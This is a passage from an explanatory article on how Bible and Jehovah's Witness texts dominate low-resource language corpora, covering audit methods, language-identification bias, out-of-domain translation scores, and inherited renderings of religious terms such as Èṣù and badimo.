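where *w* is how often a word occurs per million words of known Watchtower text and *o* is how often it occurs per million words of other text. With invented numbers, a word that occurs 90 times per million in the magazines and 10 times elsewhere scores 0.9. Penedo and colleagues kept words that scored above 0.85. The "other text" should include several Bible translations, because some older missionary Bibles also use a form of the name Jehovah, and that word alone would wrongly label them as Witness publications.

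A magazine article about coffee may contain no marker words. To find such articles, the auditor repeats the search for eight-word runs on the remaining documents, using known magazine articles as the reference text. This needs a lawful copy of the articles, which may be hard to get for the reasons that ended JW300.

The last check is for a native speaker to read a random sample that includes documents none of the programs flagged. The speaker should not see the programs' labels, which could influence the judgement, and should mark every document that is in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues asked native speakers to check documents in three languages before a final filtering step. Only about 2% of the documents labelled as Gilaki, a language of Iran, were in Gilaki, and the figure for Moroccan Arabic was just as low. The filter raised these figures to 27% for Gilaki and 4% for Moroccan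 Arabic. The religious share of everything labelled Moroccan Arabic would therefore mostly describe text in other languages.

Readers can be hard to find. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) recruited more than eighty people to label web text by language for *CommonLID*, partly by offering co-authorship to anyone who labelled at least 100 documents, but for many languages they still found only one volunteer. With only one reader, nobody can check how often two speakers would agree, and they might well differ on borderline cases such as a news report about a bishop.

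### Sampling error and units

Suppose a speaker reads 200 randomly chosen documents and finds that 120 are religious. These numbers, like the others in this part, are invented. The estimate is 60%, and the usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 percentage points either way. The true share is probably between 53% and 67%. With 20 documents, as in the Google audit, the same result would have a margin of more than 20 points. Halving the 7-point margin would take 800 documents. For the smallest languages there is no need to sample, because a speaker can read all 100 documents in a few days.

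A sample can also correct the programs' count for the whole corpus. Suppose the programs flag 7,000 of 10,000 documents. The speaker reads a sample from each group and finds that 95% of the flagged sample and 10% of the unflagged sample are religious. The estimate is then 6,650 plus 300 religious documents, or 69.5% of the corpus.

These are shares of documents, and the share of text can be quite different. If the 120 religious documents in the first example are Bible chapters and long articles, with 30 sentences of 25 tokens each, and the other 80 are short notices, with 15 sentences of 15 tokens each, the result depends heavily on the unit:

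| Unit | Religious | Other | Religious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Sentences | 3,600 | 1,200 | 75% |
| Tokens | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |

The share of documents can also be far higher than the share of tokens, for example when a website puts every verse on its own page, producing thousands of very short documents. A language model learns by predicting tokens, so the share of tokens is the best guide to what it trains on. For a translation system, the number of sentence pairs is usually more useful. The 7-point margin applies only to the share of documents. The share of tokens is generally less certain, because a few very long documents can change it greatly.

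FineWeb2's figure counts documents, so it doesn't measure how much of a language's text comes from the Bible sites. Some teams repeat certain documents during training. Penedo and colleagues tested a scheme that repeats a document up to ten times, depending on how many near-copies the crawl contained. An auditor should count a document once for each time the model trains on it.

Several Bible versions in one language cause a different problem, because each additional version raises the religious share while repeating the same stories and most of the same names. If a language has one New Testament of 8,000 verses and 8,000 sentences of other text, half of its sentences are scripture. If the crawl contains three translations of the New Testament, the share rises to 75%. Multiple versions are common. *The eBible Corpus* cites an earlier collection with over 4,000 translations in some 1,600 languages,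 an average of about 2.5 each.

Software that removes duplicates won't remove independent translations of the same book. FineWeb2's method compares sequences of five words, which works when two websites host the same translation in similar pages, but two independent translations of Luke share too few of these sequences to be matched. It makes sense to report two figures for how much of the text is religious, one counting every version of a book and one counting only a single version. The first describes what the model trains on, and the second gives a better idea of how varied the text is.

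### Language identification trained on scripture

The software that sorts web pages by language may itself increase the share of religious text. Penedo and colleagues used an identifier called GlotLID. The paper that introduced it, *GlotLID* (2023), acknowledges that many corpora for the smallest languages come from religious sources and that many Bible translations do not reflect how people use the language. *ConLID* (Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2025) reports that GlotLID's training data contains only Bible text for 1,254 of about 2,100 languages.

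An identifier of this type works mostly from short sequences of letters. A page from Luke will resemble its training text more closely than a page of football results with foreign names and slang. The identifier may assign the football page to a related language, or give it such a low confidence score that the builders discard it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a language's web pages are religious and that the identifier finds 95% of them but only 70% of the rest. The religious share of the resulting corpus is

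(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

or 58% instead of 50%. If someone trains the next identifier on that corpus, the imbalance carries over and may grow, which makes it a feedback loop.

Filters could add to the effect. FineWeb2's pipeline discards pages that contain too few of a language's most common words, or whose average word length is unusual for the language. Penedo and colleagues took these norms from Wikipedia, but for languages without a Wikipedia they used GlotLID's training text. Where that text is a Bible, the filter compares every page's vocabulary and word length with the Bible's. They tested their settings on nine languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu. These languages have much more secular text online than the smallest languages do, so the tests would probably not have revealed a bias toward scripture.

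Nobody seems to have measured the whole loop, but researchers have tested parts of it. Foroutan and colleagues trained a copy of GlotLID and scored it with F1, which combines how much of a language's text the identifier finds with how often its guesses are right, and has a maximum of 1. The copy scored 0.99 on text from the same sources as its training data and 0.89 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 360 languages. It scored 0.78 on the translations in the 95 of these languages for which it had trained only on Bible text.

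This result could mean that training on scripture makes an identifier worse at other text, but there are other explanations. The seven languages trained only on a mixture of web pages, chat logs and translation data did little better, at 0.82. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that Bible-only training is not the only cause of low scores. Many of the errors they examined were confusions between closely related languages, such as two varieties of Quechua in Ecuador, and small languages with only a Bible for training may have more close relatives. The Declaration is also a formal legal text, so the test is weak evidence of how well an identifier works on ordinary web pages.

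Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that GlotLID had an F1 of 93.0 out of 100 on Bible text and 68.6 on web text. This gap is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks, because the Bible test covered 927 languages and the web test 96, and the Bible test probably includes text that GlotLID was trained on. However, the web score may be too high. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues chose the web pages using existing identifiers, including GlotLID, so the test excluded any page that every identifier had missed.

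They also write that GlotLID "has been shown" to favour religious text when it sorts web pages, citing Penedo and colleagues. But Penedo and colleagues suggest that their corpora may be Bible-heavy either because GlotLID's training data is narrow or because many languages have little else online, and their counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of language identifier matters in small languages. Foroutan and colleagues labeled documents from FineWeb2 with their own improved identifier and compared the results with GlotLID's labels. The labels matched for 91% of documents in languages with plenty of training text and for 59% in the others. An auditor who switched identifiers could therefore get a substantially different set of documents, and perhaps a different religious share.

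To measure the bias directly, native speakers would have to collect web pages from sites they already know, without using an identifier, and label each page as religious or not. Running the identifier on these pages would show whether it recognizes a larger share of the religious pages than of the others. The effect of the filters is easier to test. Penedo and colleagues also released their unfiltered data, so anyone can calculate a language's religious share before and after filtering.

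## Testing translation and vocabulary outside religious subjects

An audit can establish that most of a language's text is religious, but measuring how well a system trained on that text handles other subjects requires an out-of-domain test, whose sentences differ in subject and style from the training text. A translation system trained on scripture and religious magazines might learn enough grammar and everyday vocabulary to translate a news report, or it might fail on subjects other than religion.

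### BLEU, chrF and vocabulary coverage

Most studies score a system's translation by comparing it with a human one, called the reference. BLEU counts how many words of the system's output also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score is

100 × *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of single words and of two-, three- and four-word runs that match, and *b* lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference.

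*Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul-English* (Vashai and Maiti, 2026) includes a verse that shows how this can mislead. The reference is "Give us help against the adversary, for the help of man is vain." The system produced "Help the adversary, for the help of man is vain." If punctuation marks count as words, the four shares are 11/12, 10/11, 9/10 and 8/9, *b* is 0.78, and the score is about 70, which is very high. But the system turned a prayer for help against an enemy into a request to help him. It also translated a sentence meaning "Today I will drink more water" as "Ill drink a little milk today". That translation scores zero because no two-word run matches, though the mistake is arguably less serious.

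Researchers therefore calculate BLEU over hundreds or thousands of sentences, where such accidents partly cancel out. Scores from different languages or test sets are still hard to compare, so it is safest to compare systems tested on the same sentences. As a rough guide, *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* treats translations scoring below 3 as too poor to convey even the gist of a text.

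chrF compares runs of characters instead of words. A word with the right stem and the wrong ending earns partial credit under chrF and none under BLEU, which makes chrF fairer to languages that build long words out of many parts.

Vocabulary coverage is the share of the words in a test that also occur in the training text. Developers can calculate it before they have a translation system. The count should use whole words rather than the short pieces that a system splits them into, because nearly all of those pieces will occur somewhere in the training text.

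Coverage can fall sharply even within the Bible. *Context Volume Drives Performance* (2026) uses Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers, to examine a common situation in which translators have finished the New Testament but not the Old. The training text lacked 8.1% of the English words in held-back New Testament verses and 25.9% of those in the Old Testament.

### Why religious test sets overstate quality

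The easiest way to get test sentences is to hold back part of the training corpus, as Masakhane did with JW300. Verses held back from a Bible share names and stock phrases with the rest of the text, and some nearly repeat verses that the system trained on. *Omnilingual MT* recommends the Gospel of John as a test set, partly because it differs most from the other Gospels, but about 30% of its verses are still very close in meaning to verses in other books. Large models were probably also trained on the whole Bible in English, so a few names in a verse may be enough for a model to produce the rest from memory.

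*Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* provides the clearest measurement of the effect. The study took mBART, a model already trained on web text in many languages, trained it further on 100,000 sentence pairs from JW300 and tested it on three kinds of text. One was FLORES, a set of Wikipedia sentences with professional translations. The BLEU scores for translation into English were:

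| Language | JW300 test | FLORES test | Bible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 43.7 | 42.0 | 17.9 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| Yorùbá | 22.0 | 7.9 | 1.5 |

The Xhosa system scored slightly higher than the Afrikaans one on the JW300 test, but less than half as high on Wikipedia sentences. The Afrikaans system probably did better on Wikipedia because Afrikaans is closely related to English and mBART had already been trained on 242 million tokens of it, compared with 13 million of Xhosa and none of Yorùbá.

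Some of the Xhosa gap may arise because Witness magazines are easier to translate than Wikipedia. A version of mBART trained on crawled web pages instead of JW300 also scored higher on the JW300 test than on Wikipedia, by 27.8 to 19.7. Its gap was 8 points, compared with 26 for the JW300-trained model, so easier sentences might explain about a third of the 26-point gap. They may explain less, because the crawled pages could include some from jw.org.

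Adding more Witness text helped little. The FLORES score for Yorùbá stayed at 7.9 when the training data grew from 100,000 pairs to all 472,000, and the score for Xhosa rose only from 19.9 to 22.8 with 866,000 pairs. At 100,000 pairs each, JW300 gave a higher score than the web crawl for Yorùbá (7.9 against 5.0) and about the same for Xhosa, while the crawl was better for Afrikaans. In the two languages with the least text in mBART's pretraining data, careful translations on a narrow range of subjects worked at least as well as noisy ones on many subjects.

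Vashai and Maiti's Tangkhul study shows why a single high score needs checking. Tangkhul has roughly 150,000 to 200,000 speakers, most of them in north-east India. Vashai and Maiti collected 38,336 sentence pairs, mostly from the Bible, with some from stories and conversation, and used them to train ByT5-large, a model that processes text byte by byte and so handles unusual letters well. It reached a BLEU score of 39.97, but the test sentences came from the same corpus, and the study doesn't report a separate score for the conversational ones.

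The test may also contain sentences from the training data. The score covers 3,856 sentences, but the validation and test portions hold only 3,834 in total, so at least 22 must have come from the training portion. The researchers' description could mean that they drew the 3,856 sentences at random from the whole corpus, in which case about nine in ten came from the training portion. The score is therefore very weak evidence of how the system would translate an ordinary conversation.

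In a sample of 100 sentences checked by hand, Vashai and Maiti noticed two main problems. The system swapped words, such as water and milk, and changed the tone of casual remarks. For example, "Stop hanging out at night" became "No night exploration again?" Water and milk are both common in the Bible, so checking vocabulary coverage would not have predicted the water and milk error. Spelling may have contributed to it, because the sentence has *taru* for water, while the paper elsewhere gives *tara* with a mark under the last letter.

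A smaller model trained on the same data also failed on scripture. It translated an instruction to make poles of acacia wood and cover them with gold as "You shall make acacia wood and acacia wood", and produced that sentence twice. Builders should therefore include some religious sentences in their tests, since a system that fails on these as well has a problem that goes beyond the domain of its training data.

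### Yorùbá and the MENYO-20k test

Masakhane's researchers reported surprisingly high scores for Yorùbá translation outside religious subjects, but they tested only 39 sentences about COVID-19 and 80 from TED talks. Adelani, Ruiter and colleagues (2021) ran the first large test of this kind in *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation*. They built MENYO-20k, a set of 20,100 sentence pairs from news, talks, a novel, software, proverbs and other sources, and reserved 6,633 pairs for testing.

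The researchers trained one system on about 31,000 Bible verses, another on about 460,000 sentence pairs from JW300, a third on both, and a fourth on both plus 10,070 general-domain pairs from MENYO-20k. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores for translation from Yorùbá into English.

| Test text | Bible | JW300 | JW300 and Bible | Both plus general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
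| News | 0.9 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| TED talks | 2.1 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| Book | 2.4 | 9.6 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Software and IT | 0.9 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Whole test | 1.4 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 14.0 |

The general pairs made up only 2% of the fourth system's training text, but they raised the overall score by 3.2 points. The Bible, with three times as many pairs, had added 1.2. In the other direction, into Yorùbá, the general pairs added 2.8 points and the Bible 0.6. Scores for software and IT rose the most with general text, even though that text included only 356 sentences on the subject. The score for the book rose little, probably because the book's style was already fairly close to that of the religious text.

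The news scores probably make JW300 look more useful than it is. More than a third of the news in MENYO-20k (3,508 of 9,488 sentences) comes from the Witnesses' own newsroom, which mostly reports on the persecution of members and sometimes quotes the Bible. Adelani and colleagues checked that none of these sentences were in JW300. But if they split the news at random, about 1,150 of the 3,102 news test sentences have the same publisher as the training text. Anyone who reuses the set to study religious text should score these sentences separately.

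Vocabulary coverage predicted the scores poorly. JW300 contained 91% of the English words in the software test but did badly on it. Software texts probably use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. A magazine reader knows *save* and *window*, for example, but would seldom see them in an instruction to save a file before closing a window. Adelani and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model trained on one text is worse at predicting another. A model trained on JW300 had a perplexity of 765 on the English software sentences, despite the good coverage.

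Across the test domains, the correlation between coverage and BLEU was 0.15 for English and 0.28 for Yorùbá. Perplexity correlated somewhat more strongly with BLEU, at −0.37 and −0.46. Adelani and colleagues conclude that translation quality depends mainly on differences in how the texts are composed. That seems too strong, since a correlation of −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in BLEU. Low coverage is a useful warning, but a text with high coverage may still be translated badly.

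Native speakers' ratings also conflicted with BLEU scores. Four speakers rated 100 translations into Yorùbá from each of several systems on a five-point scale. Google's translations scored 3.69 for preserving meaning, compared with 3.12 for a system trained on religious and general text, but Google's BLEU score was 3.7 and the other system's was 12.4.

The main reason is that Google's system often left out the accents and dots of Yorùbá spelling, and BLEU counts a word without them as wrong. Without its marks, *ede* could mean language, crayfish, trap or balcony, but readers can usually tell which from the sentence. When a program restored the marks, Google's BLEU score rose to 10.6. The raters found the other system more fluent, by 4.57 to 3.74. A fluent translation that has lost part of the meaning is risky because users may trust it.

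Later work found the same weakness in other African languages. Adelani, Alabi and colleagues (2022), in *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!*, assembled news translations in 16 languages. The religious text available for these languages ranged from 8,000 sentence pairs in Ghomálá' to 872,000 in Swahili. According to *Natural language processing for African languages*, the performance of models trained only on religious text dropped most on news in languages where that text was scarce. The smallest drop was 59.3%, for Nigerian Pidgin, which is an easy case because it is so similar to English. In the three language pairs tested this way, a pretrained model with 2,500 news sentences beat a system trained from scratch on news and a much larger amount of religious text.

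### Guinea-Bissau Creole

Hardly any small language has as much parallel text as the Yorùbá part of JW300. Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) studied a more typical case, Guinea-Bissau Creole (Kiriol), in *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*. They gathered 38,578 sentence pairs with both English and Portuguese. Of these, 29,876 came from the Bible, 7,099 from the Witnesses' publications and 1,603 from a bilingual dictionary.

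The dictionary's example sentences cover everyday subjects. One means "My grandfather suffered a heart attack." Rowe and colleagues kept 1,000 of these sentences for testing and trained small translation systems from scratch on different mixtures of the remaining text. They trained each system five times in each of four directions, to and from English and Portuguese. The table shows average BLEU scores.

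| Training text | Bible test | Watchtower test | Dictionary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 21.2 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Watchtower | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Bible and Watchtower | 20.6 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Both plus 300 dictionary sentences | 21.4 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Both plus 600 dictionary sentences | 20.8 | 8.5 | 9.7 |

A system trained on the Bible and *The Watchtower* scored about four-fifths lower on dictionary sentences than on Bible verses. Adding 300 dictionary sentences, less than 1% of the training text, nearly doubled the dictionary score and did not lower the scores on religious tests. Repeating the 600 sentences five times during training raised the average to 10.9, but ten repetitions lowered it to 10.0. The best mixture, which also included a word list and a few extra paragraphs from the Witnesses, reached 11.9.

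However, a native speaker who rated 25 translations from each system in each direction saw almost no improvement from the 600 sentences. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both systems were still too poor for the difference to matter to a reader. The added sentences also came from the same dictionary as the test, so the gain in BLEU may exaggerate the benefit, much as a Bible test does for a system trained on the Bible. The systems may have learned to write short sentences in the dictionary's style without getting much better at everyday Kiriol. A second test from another source, such as radio transcripts, would help show whether this happened.

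Sentence length also had a large effect. Systems trained on the shorter half of the religious sentences averaged 3.3 on the dictionary test, while those trained on the longer half averaged 1.2. To measure the effect of subject matter, a builder should therefore choose test sentences about as long as the training sentences.

### Religious text compared with other narrow text

A system trained on any narrow range of text tends to do badly on other kinds. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) reports a similar loss for Bhili, a language of India, with no religious text involved. A system trained on government text to translate Bhili into Hindi scored 60.09 on similar text and 33.40 on text from NCERT, a school textbook publisher. Both scores are in chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words.

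Training on JW300 can carry over to other subjects better than training on government documents. In *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, mBART trained on 50,000 pairs of Sinhala government documents scored 38.8 on similar documents and 9.2 on FLORES, a loss of 76%. With 50,000 pairs from JW300, the corresponding loss was 61% for both Xhosa and Yorùbá. The comparison is loose because the languages differ, but it gives no reason to think that magazine text generalises worse than official documents.

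Whether Watchtower text or Bible text makes better training material is less clear. The magazines seem to work better for Yorùbá, but JW300 is much larger than the Bible. In Kiriol the Bible did better, but it supplied more than four times as much text, and the Watchtower paragraphs were often much longer than the dictionary sentences in the test. Adding the magazines to the Kiriol Bible raised the dictionary score by only about half a point, which could be chance.

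*Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* includes one comparison of JW300 and the Bible using equal amounts of text. With 1,000 sentence pairs from each, the Afrikaans-to-English system scored 28.8 on FLORES when trained on JW300 and 20.5 when trained on the Bible. The Xhosa and Yorùbá systems barely worked with so little text. The magazines in JW300 are probably more useful per pair for general translation because they cover modern subjects in plainer prose, but a result from one direction in one language is weak evidence. A builder with lawful access to both sources could test this by training on equal samples of similar sentence length.

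### Word similarity in Twi

Vocabulary tests can also show whether a model has learned how words relate to each other. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. To test them, researchers check whether the embeddings rank pairs of words in the same order as people's similarity ratings do. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

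Alabi, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2019), in *Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages*, translated a standard English list of 353 word pairs into Twi and Yorùbá. Twi embeddings trained on the Bible reached a correlation of 0.354 with human similarity ratings, and adding a small amount of Wikipedia text raised this to 0.388. When they added JW300 and other text from jw.org, more than 15 million tokens in all, the correlation was 0.386.

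The Witness text seemed to add nothing, but this may have been because it was mixed with a Bible in a different dialect. The Twi Bible is mainly in Asante and the Witness text mainly in Akuapem, and the two dialects spell most words differently. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* later used the same method on JW300 alone and obtained 0.421. In Yorùbá, where dialect was less of a problem, a large collection of mostly JW300 text also did best, with 0.391 against 0.322 for a small set of clean texts.

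These results count in favour of JW300, because the English list consists of general words, most of them unrelated to religion. But the Twi advantage is small. Only 274 of the 353 pairs were usable in Twi, so each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. Alabi and colleagues also reached 0.437 from the Bible and Wikipedia with a different method that makes more use of the characters in each word.

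The test may be easier for models trained on religious text than it appears. Alabi and colleagues left out the 79 pairs containing words that Twi expresses with a longer phrase. In Yorùbá, the words that needed phrases were mostly from science and technology, such as *keyboard* and *laboratory*. If the same was true of Twi, the test omitted many of the words that a religious corpus is least likely to teach. The similarity ratings also came from English speakers, with changes to only two pairs for Twi. A good correlation with these ratings doesn't rule out mistranslated religious terms or a religious slant in what a model writes. Such a slant also appeared in the Twi models' sentence completions.

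### Evidence from newer models

The Yorùbá and Twi studies describe systems that are several generations old. Even in 2021, Google's system, which had trained on far more varied text, scored 22.4 from Yorùbá into English on MENYO-20k, compared with 18.2 for the best system that Adelani and colleagues built. Current large models have trained on much more text in other languages, and cross-lingual transfer might let them draw on English text about software or medicine. This could narrow the gap between scores on religious and general text, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a large model's scores separately for each in Yorùbá, Twi, Kiriol or Tangkhul.

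The closest recent result is for Kokborok, another language of north-east India. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) describes a system trained on 36,052 sentence pairs, which included both Bible text and professional translations of general text. It scored 38.56 on general sentences and 28.03 on Bible verses when translating into English. Including suitable general text in the training data can therefore prevent a drop in quality outside religious subjects. However, the general test sentences resembled part of the training data, so the system might still translate text on a new subject poorly.

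A builder can test a large model by having it translate a few hundred religious sentences and a few hundred general ones of similar length, then scoring the two sets separately. Speakers of the language should write the general sentences and keep them offline, because a recent model may have seen the answers to a public test such as MENYO-20k, which has been available since 2021. Ideally, the speakers would also rate the translations for meaning without knowing which system produced them.

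## Checking the words a model uses for gods, spirits and worship

Religious terms need a separate check because a translation system can do well on a general test and still mistranslate the name of someone's god. If it writes "Satan" for another deity's name in the middle of a 20-word sentence and gets every other word right, the sentence still has a BLEU score of about 86. If the human reference translation also has "Satan", the score is 100.

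A model usually repeats words for gods, spirits and worship that translators chose long before it was trained. Some choices follow a denomination's doctrine, such as the Witnesses' wording for the holy spirit. Others come from missionaries who used the name of a local deity for a figure in the Bible.

### Doctrinal wording in the New World Translation

The New World Translation differs from most other versions in a few well-known places:

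| Place | New World Translation | Most other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis 1:2 | God's active force | the Spirit of God |
| John 1:1 | the Word was a god | the Word was God |
| The Greek word *stauros* | torture stake | cross |
| 237 places in the New Testament | Jehovah | Lord or God |

The Hebrew word in Genesis 1:2, *ruach*, can mean breath, wind or spirit. The Witnesses believe that the holy spirit is God's power at work, not a person, and "active force" fits that belief. Christians who believe in the Trinity object that the phrase rules out their reading, whereas "spirit" allows both. The Witnesses' wording of John 1:1 likewise fits their belief that Jesus is distinct from God and subordinate to him. In 1953 the New Testament scholar Bruce Metzger listed that verse among six he thought they had mistranslated. The Witnesses prefer "stake" to "cross" because *stauros* originally meant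 an upright post, while critics reply that by Roman times it could also mean a cross. Charles Francis Potter, a Unitarian theologian, called "stake" a peculiarity in a translation he otherwise praised.

The divine name is by far the most frequent of these choices. "Jehovah" occurs 6,979 times in the Old Testament, where the Hebrew has the four letters YHWH and many English Bibles print "LORD". Its use in the New Testament is more disputed, because no surviving Greek manuscript contains it there. The translators argued that the first manuscripts had the name in quotations from the Old Testament and that later copyists replaced it.

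Scholars have disagreed about how far doctrine shaped the translation as a whole. Samuel Haas, reviewing its first Old Testament volume in 1955, saw religious bias most clearly in the use of "Jehovah". Benjamin Kedar-Kopfstein, who studied translations of the Hebrew Bible, said in 1989 that he had never found any biased intent in it. His judgement is useful evidence about the Old Testament, but it doesn't settle the disputes over the translation from Greek.

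These choices spread to other languages because the Witnesses translate their Bible mainly from the English edition, checking it against the Hebrew and Greek. A team starts from a list of English terms, with related words such as "atonement" and "propitiation" grouped together, and agrees on an equivalent for each. In the Swahili edition, Jesus tells his followers in Matthew 16:24 to take up a *mti wa mateso*, roughly a "post of torture", where other Swahili Bibles use *msalaba*, "cross". Swahili has enough other text for a model to learn *msalaba* as the usual word. In a language where most of the text comes from the Witnesses, their term might be the only one in the training data.

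*Towards Neural Machine Translation for Edoid Languages* (2020) prints an example in which the system added "Jehova" to a translation into Èdó, a Nigerian language. The English sentence asked what reading Bible accounts can help us to do, and neither it nor the human reference translation contains the name. Another test sentence in the paper describes a man "serving at Bethel", the Witnesses' name for their offices, so the text probably came from their publications. One sentence is weak evidence of how often this happens, and the system might add the name less often to sentences that aren't about religion.

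### How Èṣù became the devil

In the traditional religion of the Yorùbá, who live mainly in Nigeria and Benin, Èṣù is a messenger deity. He inspects sacrifices, punishes people who neglect them and watches over crossroads and markets. He is also a trickster. YorubaName's *“Èṣù” isn’t “the Devil”; But You Knew That Already* (2016) retells a story in which he walks between two close friends wearing an outfit that is red on one side and black on the other. Each friend sees only one colour, and the argument that follows ends their friendship.

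Samuel Ajayi Crowther, a Yorùbá speaker who became the Anglican Church's first African bishop, used Èṣù's name for the devil. His Yorùbá vocabulary of 1843 defines Èṣù as "Satan, demon, adversary, fiend", according to *Linguistic power in mid-19th century correspondence from the Church Missionary Society* (Nickel, 2015). A collection of 15 Yorùbá hymns from 1857 uses the name for the devil eight times. Global Voices' *The Yoruba campaign to correct a 140-year-old localization error* (2025) places this usage in Crowther's later Bible translation, which it says he was asked to begin in 1860.

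Translation systems train on verses with this rendering. Oriire's *How African Spirituality Became Tied to Satan* prints Revelation 20:10 in English and Yorùbá, with "the devil that deceived them" rendered as *Esu ti o tan won je*. Each further Bible translation that keeps the rendering adds another copy of the pairing between "devil" and *Esu*.

Crowther had other words for the devil. In the Lord's Prayer he translated "evil" as *bìlísì*, which comes from Iblis, the Arabic name for the devil, and elsewhere he sometimes wrote *Sàtánì*. YorubaName asks why he did not use these words throughout, but also says the choice of Èṣù made some sense, because the Yorùbá had no figure like the Christian devil and had reason to be wary of a god who could ruin a friendship out of boredom.

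Because Èṣù came to be equated with Satan, families gave up names such as Èṣùbíyìí ("Èṣù gave birth to this"), sometimes changing them to Olúbíyìí. Many Yorùbá people object to the equation. Since 2014, followers of the traditional religion have campaigned every 24 December under the slogan "Esu is not Satan", and in 2024 they marched in Lagos, Osogbo and other cities. Akanbi Ifadola Afofun, a priest who took part, told Global Voices that Èṣù keeps order in the cosmos and does not fight a higher god for supremacy. A 2022 column in the Nigerian newspaper ThisDay calls Crowther's translation innocent but wrong. But when the journalist Remi Oyeyemi criticised the translation, his article drew furious replies, according to OkayAfrica's *Esu is Not the Devil*.

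Academic writing mostly supports the objection. Adebowale (2016) concludes that Yorùbá traditional religion, unlike the Yorùbá Bible, does not treat Èṣù as evil personified. The theologian Bolaji Idowu thought the nearest biblical figure was the Satan of the Book of Job, who appears among God's ministers and needs God's permission to test Job. Igboin, in *Olódumare and Esu in Yorubá Religious Thought*, is less willing to defend Èṣù, since the deity is tricky and people trace many misfortunes to him, but he argues that the name now refers to several beings. A Christian who says "Èṣù" means the devil of the Bible, a Muslim means the Satan of the Quran, and a traditional worshipper means the messenger.

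If Igboin is right, "devil" is a good translation of *Èṣù* in a sermon but not at a shrine. He adds that human interpreters make the same mistake. When a priest at a shrine mentions Èṣù to a Western visitor, the interpreter will most likely say "Satan".

### Google Translate's correction and relapse

A linguist's first-hand account on YorubaName describes how Google Translate handled *Èṣù*. In October 2015, a Kenyan writer pointed him to a complaint that the system translated "devil" and "Satan" as *Èṣù*. In January 2016, by then working at Google on an unrelated project, he asked for suggestions on Facebook and persuaded the engineers to change the translations. About a week later, the system left *Èṣù* untranslated and rendered "devil" as *Bìlísì*, "Satan" as *Sàtánì* and "demon" as *ànjọ̀nú*.

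About a year after he left the company, people told him that Google Translate was again translating *Èṣù* as "devil", "demon" and "Satan". He returned to Google in February 2019 and later reported that the corrections were back.

Afofun credits the campaign with the change. The linguist's account is stronger evidence because he describes what he did and when. He had forgotten the 2015 complaint when something else, which he does not name, brought the issue to his attention in January 2016. The campaign could have played a part, but nothing in his account shows that it did. He does not explain the relapse. Google may have replaced the corrected system with a newer one trained on much the same text. A correction that engineers make by hand, outside the training data, could easily disappear this way.

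He also says the engineers "likely" got their data from the Bible, a reasonable guess that Google does not seem to have confirmed. No one appears to have published a systematic test of how the current system translates the word, so the behaviour before 2019 is weak evidence of what a user would see in 2026.

### Ancestors and God in Setswana

The missionary Robert Moffat published a New Testament in Setswana, a language of Botswana and South Africa, in 1840 and the whole Bible in 1857. He translated "demons" as *badimo*, the Setswana word for the ancestors, to whom many Batswana look for protection. *Consuming a Colonial Cultural Bomb* (1999) examines this choice in passages such as Matthew 8, where Jesus drives demons out of two men, and in the first Setswana dictionaries. The article treats the choice as an example of colonisers using people's own language to subordinate them.

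For God, Moffat used *Modimo*, an existing word for a supreme being. It shares a root with *badimo*, the word for ancestors, which his Bible used for demons. A scholar of Moffat's Bible has also argued that it replaced a genderless *Modimo* with a male God. Setswana does not distinguish "he" from "she", so a system translating into English has to choose a pronoun, and training on Bible text will lead it to choose "he". The same problem arises in Yorùbá. Igboin cites the philosopher Kola Abimbola's view that people should not think of Olódùmarè, the highest Yorùbá deity, as male or female.

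Dube's *The Bible in the Bush* discusses some of the first written responses from Setswana readers, who did not simply accept the printed words. It quotes an 1890 letter to a newspaper from Sebotseng Loatile, who wrote that "when we read our Bible we change the letters with our mouths". A corpus made from that Bible contains only the printed letters. A model trained on such text could plausibly translate *badimo* as "demons", but there seems to be no published test of this.

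### Why a common translation becomes the default

Suppose that a deity's name occurs 1,000 times in a system's training text. In 950 cases the matching English sentence has "devil", and in the other 50 it keeps the name. These numbers, like the others in this part, are invented. A system that did nothing but count would estimate the probability of "devil" as

950 / 1,000 = 0.95

If a model always chose the likeliest translation, it would write "devil" every time, so a rendering found in 95% of the text would appear in 100% of the output.

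An engineer could try to reverse this by giving the 50 other examples more weight. If each counts *w* times, they outweigh the rest when

50*w* > 950, so *w* > 19

At exactly 19 the two translations are tied. Without weighting, the engineer would need 901 new examples that keep the name.

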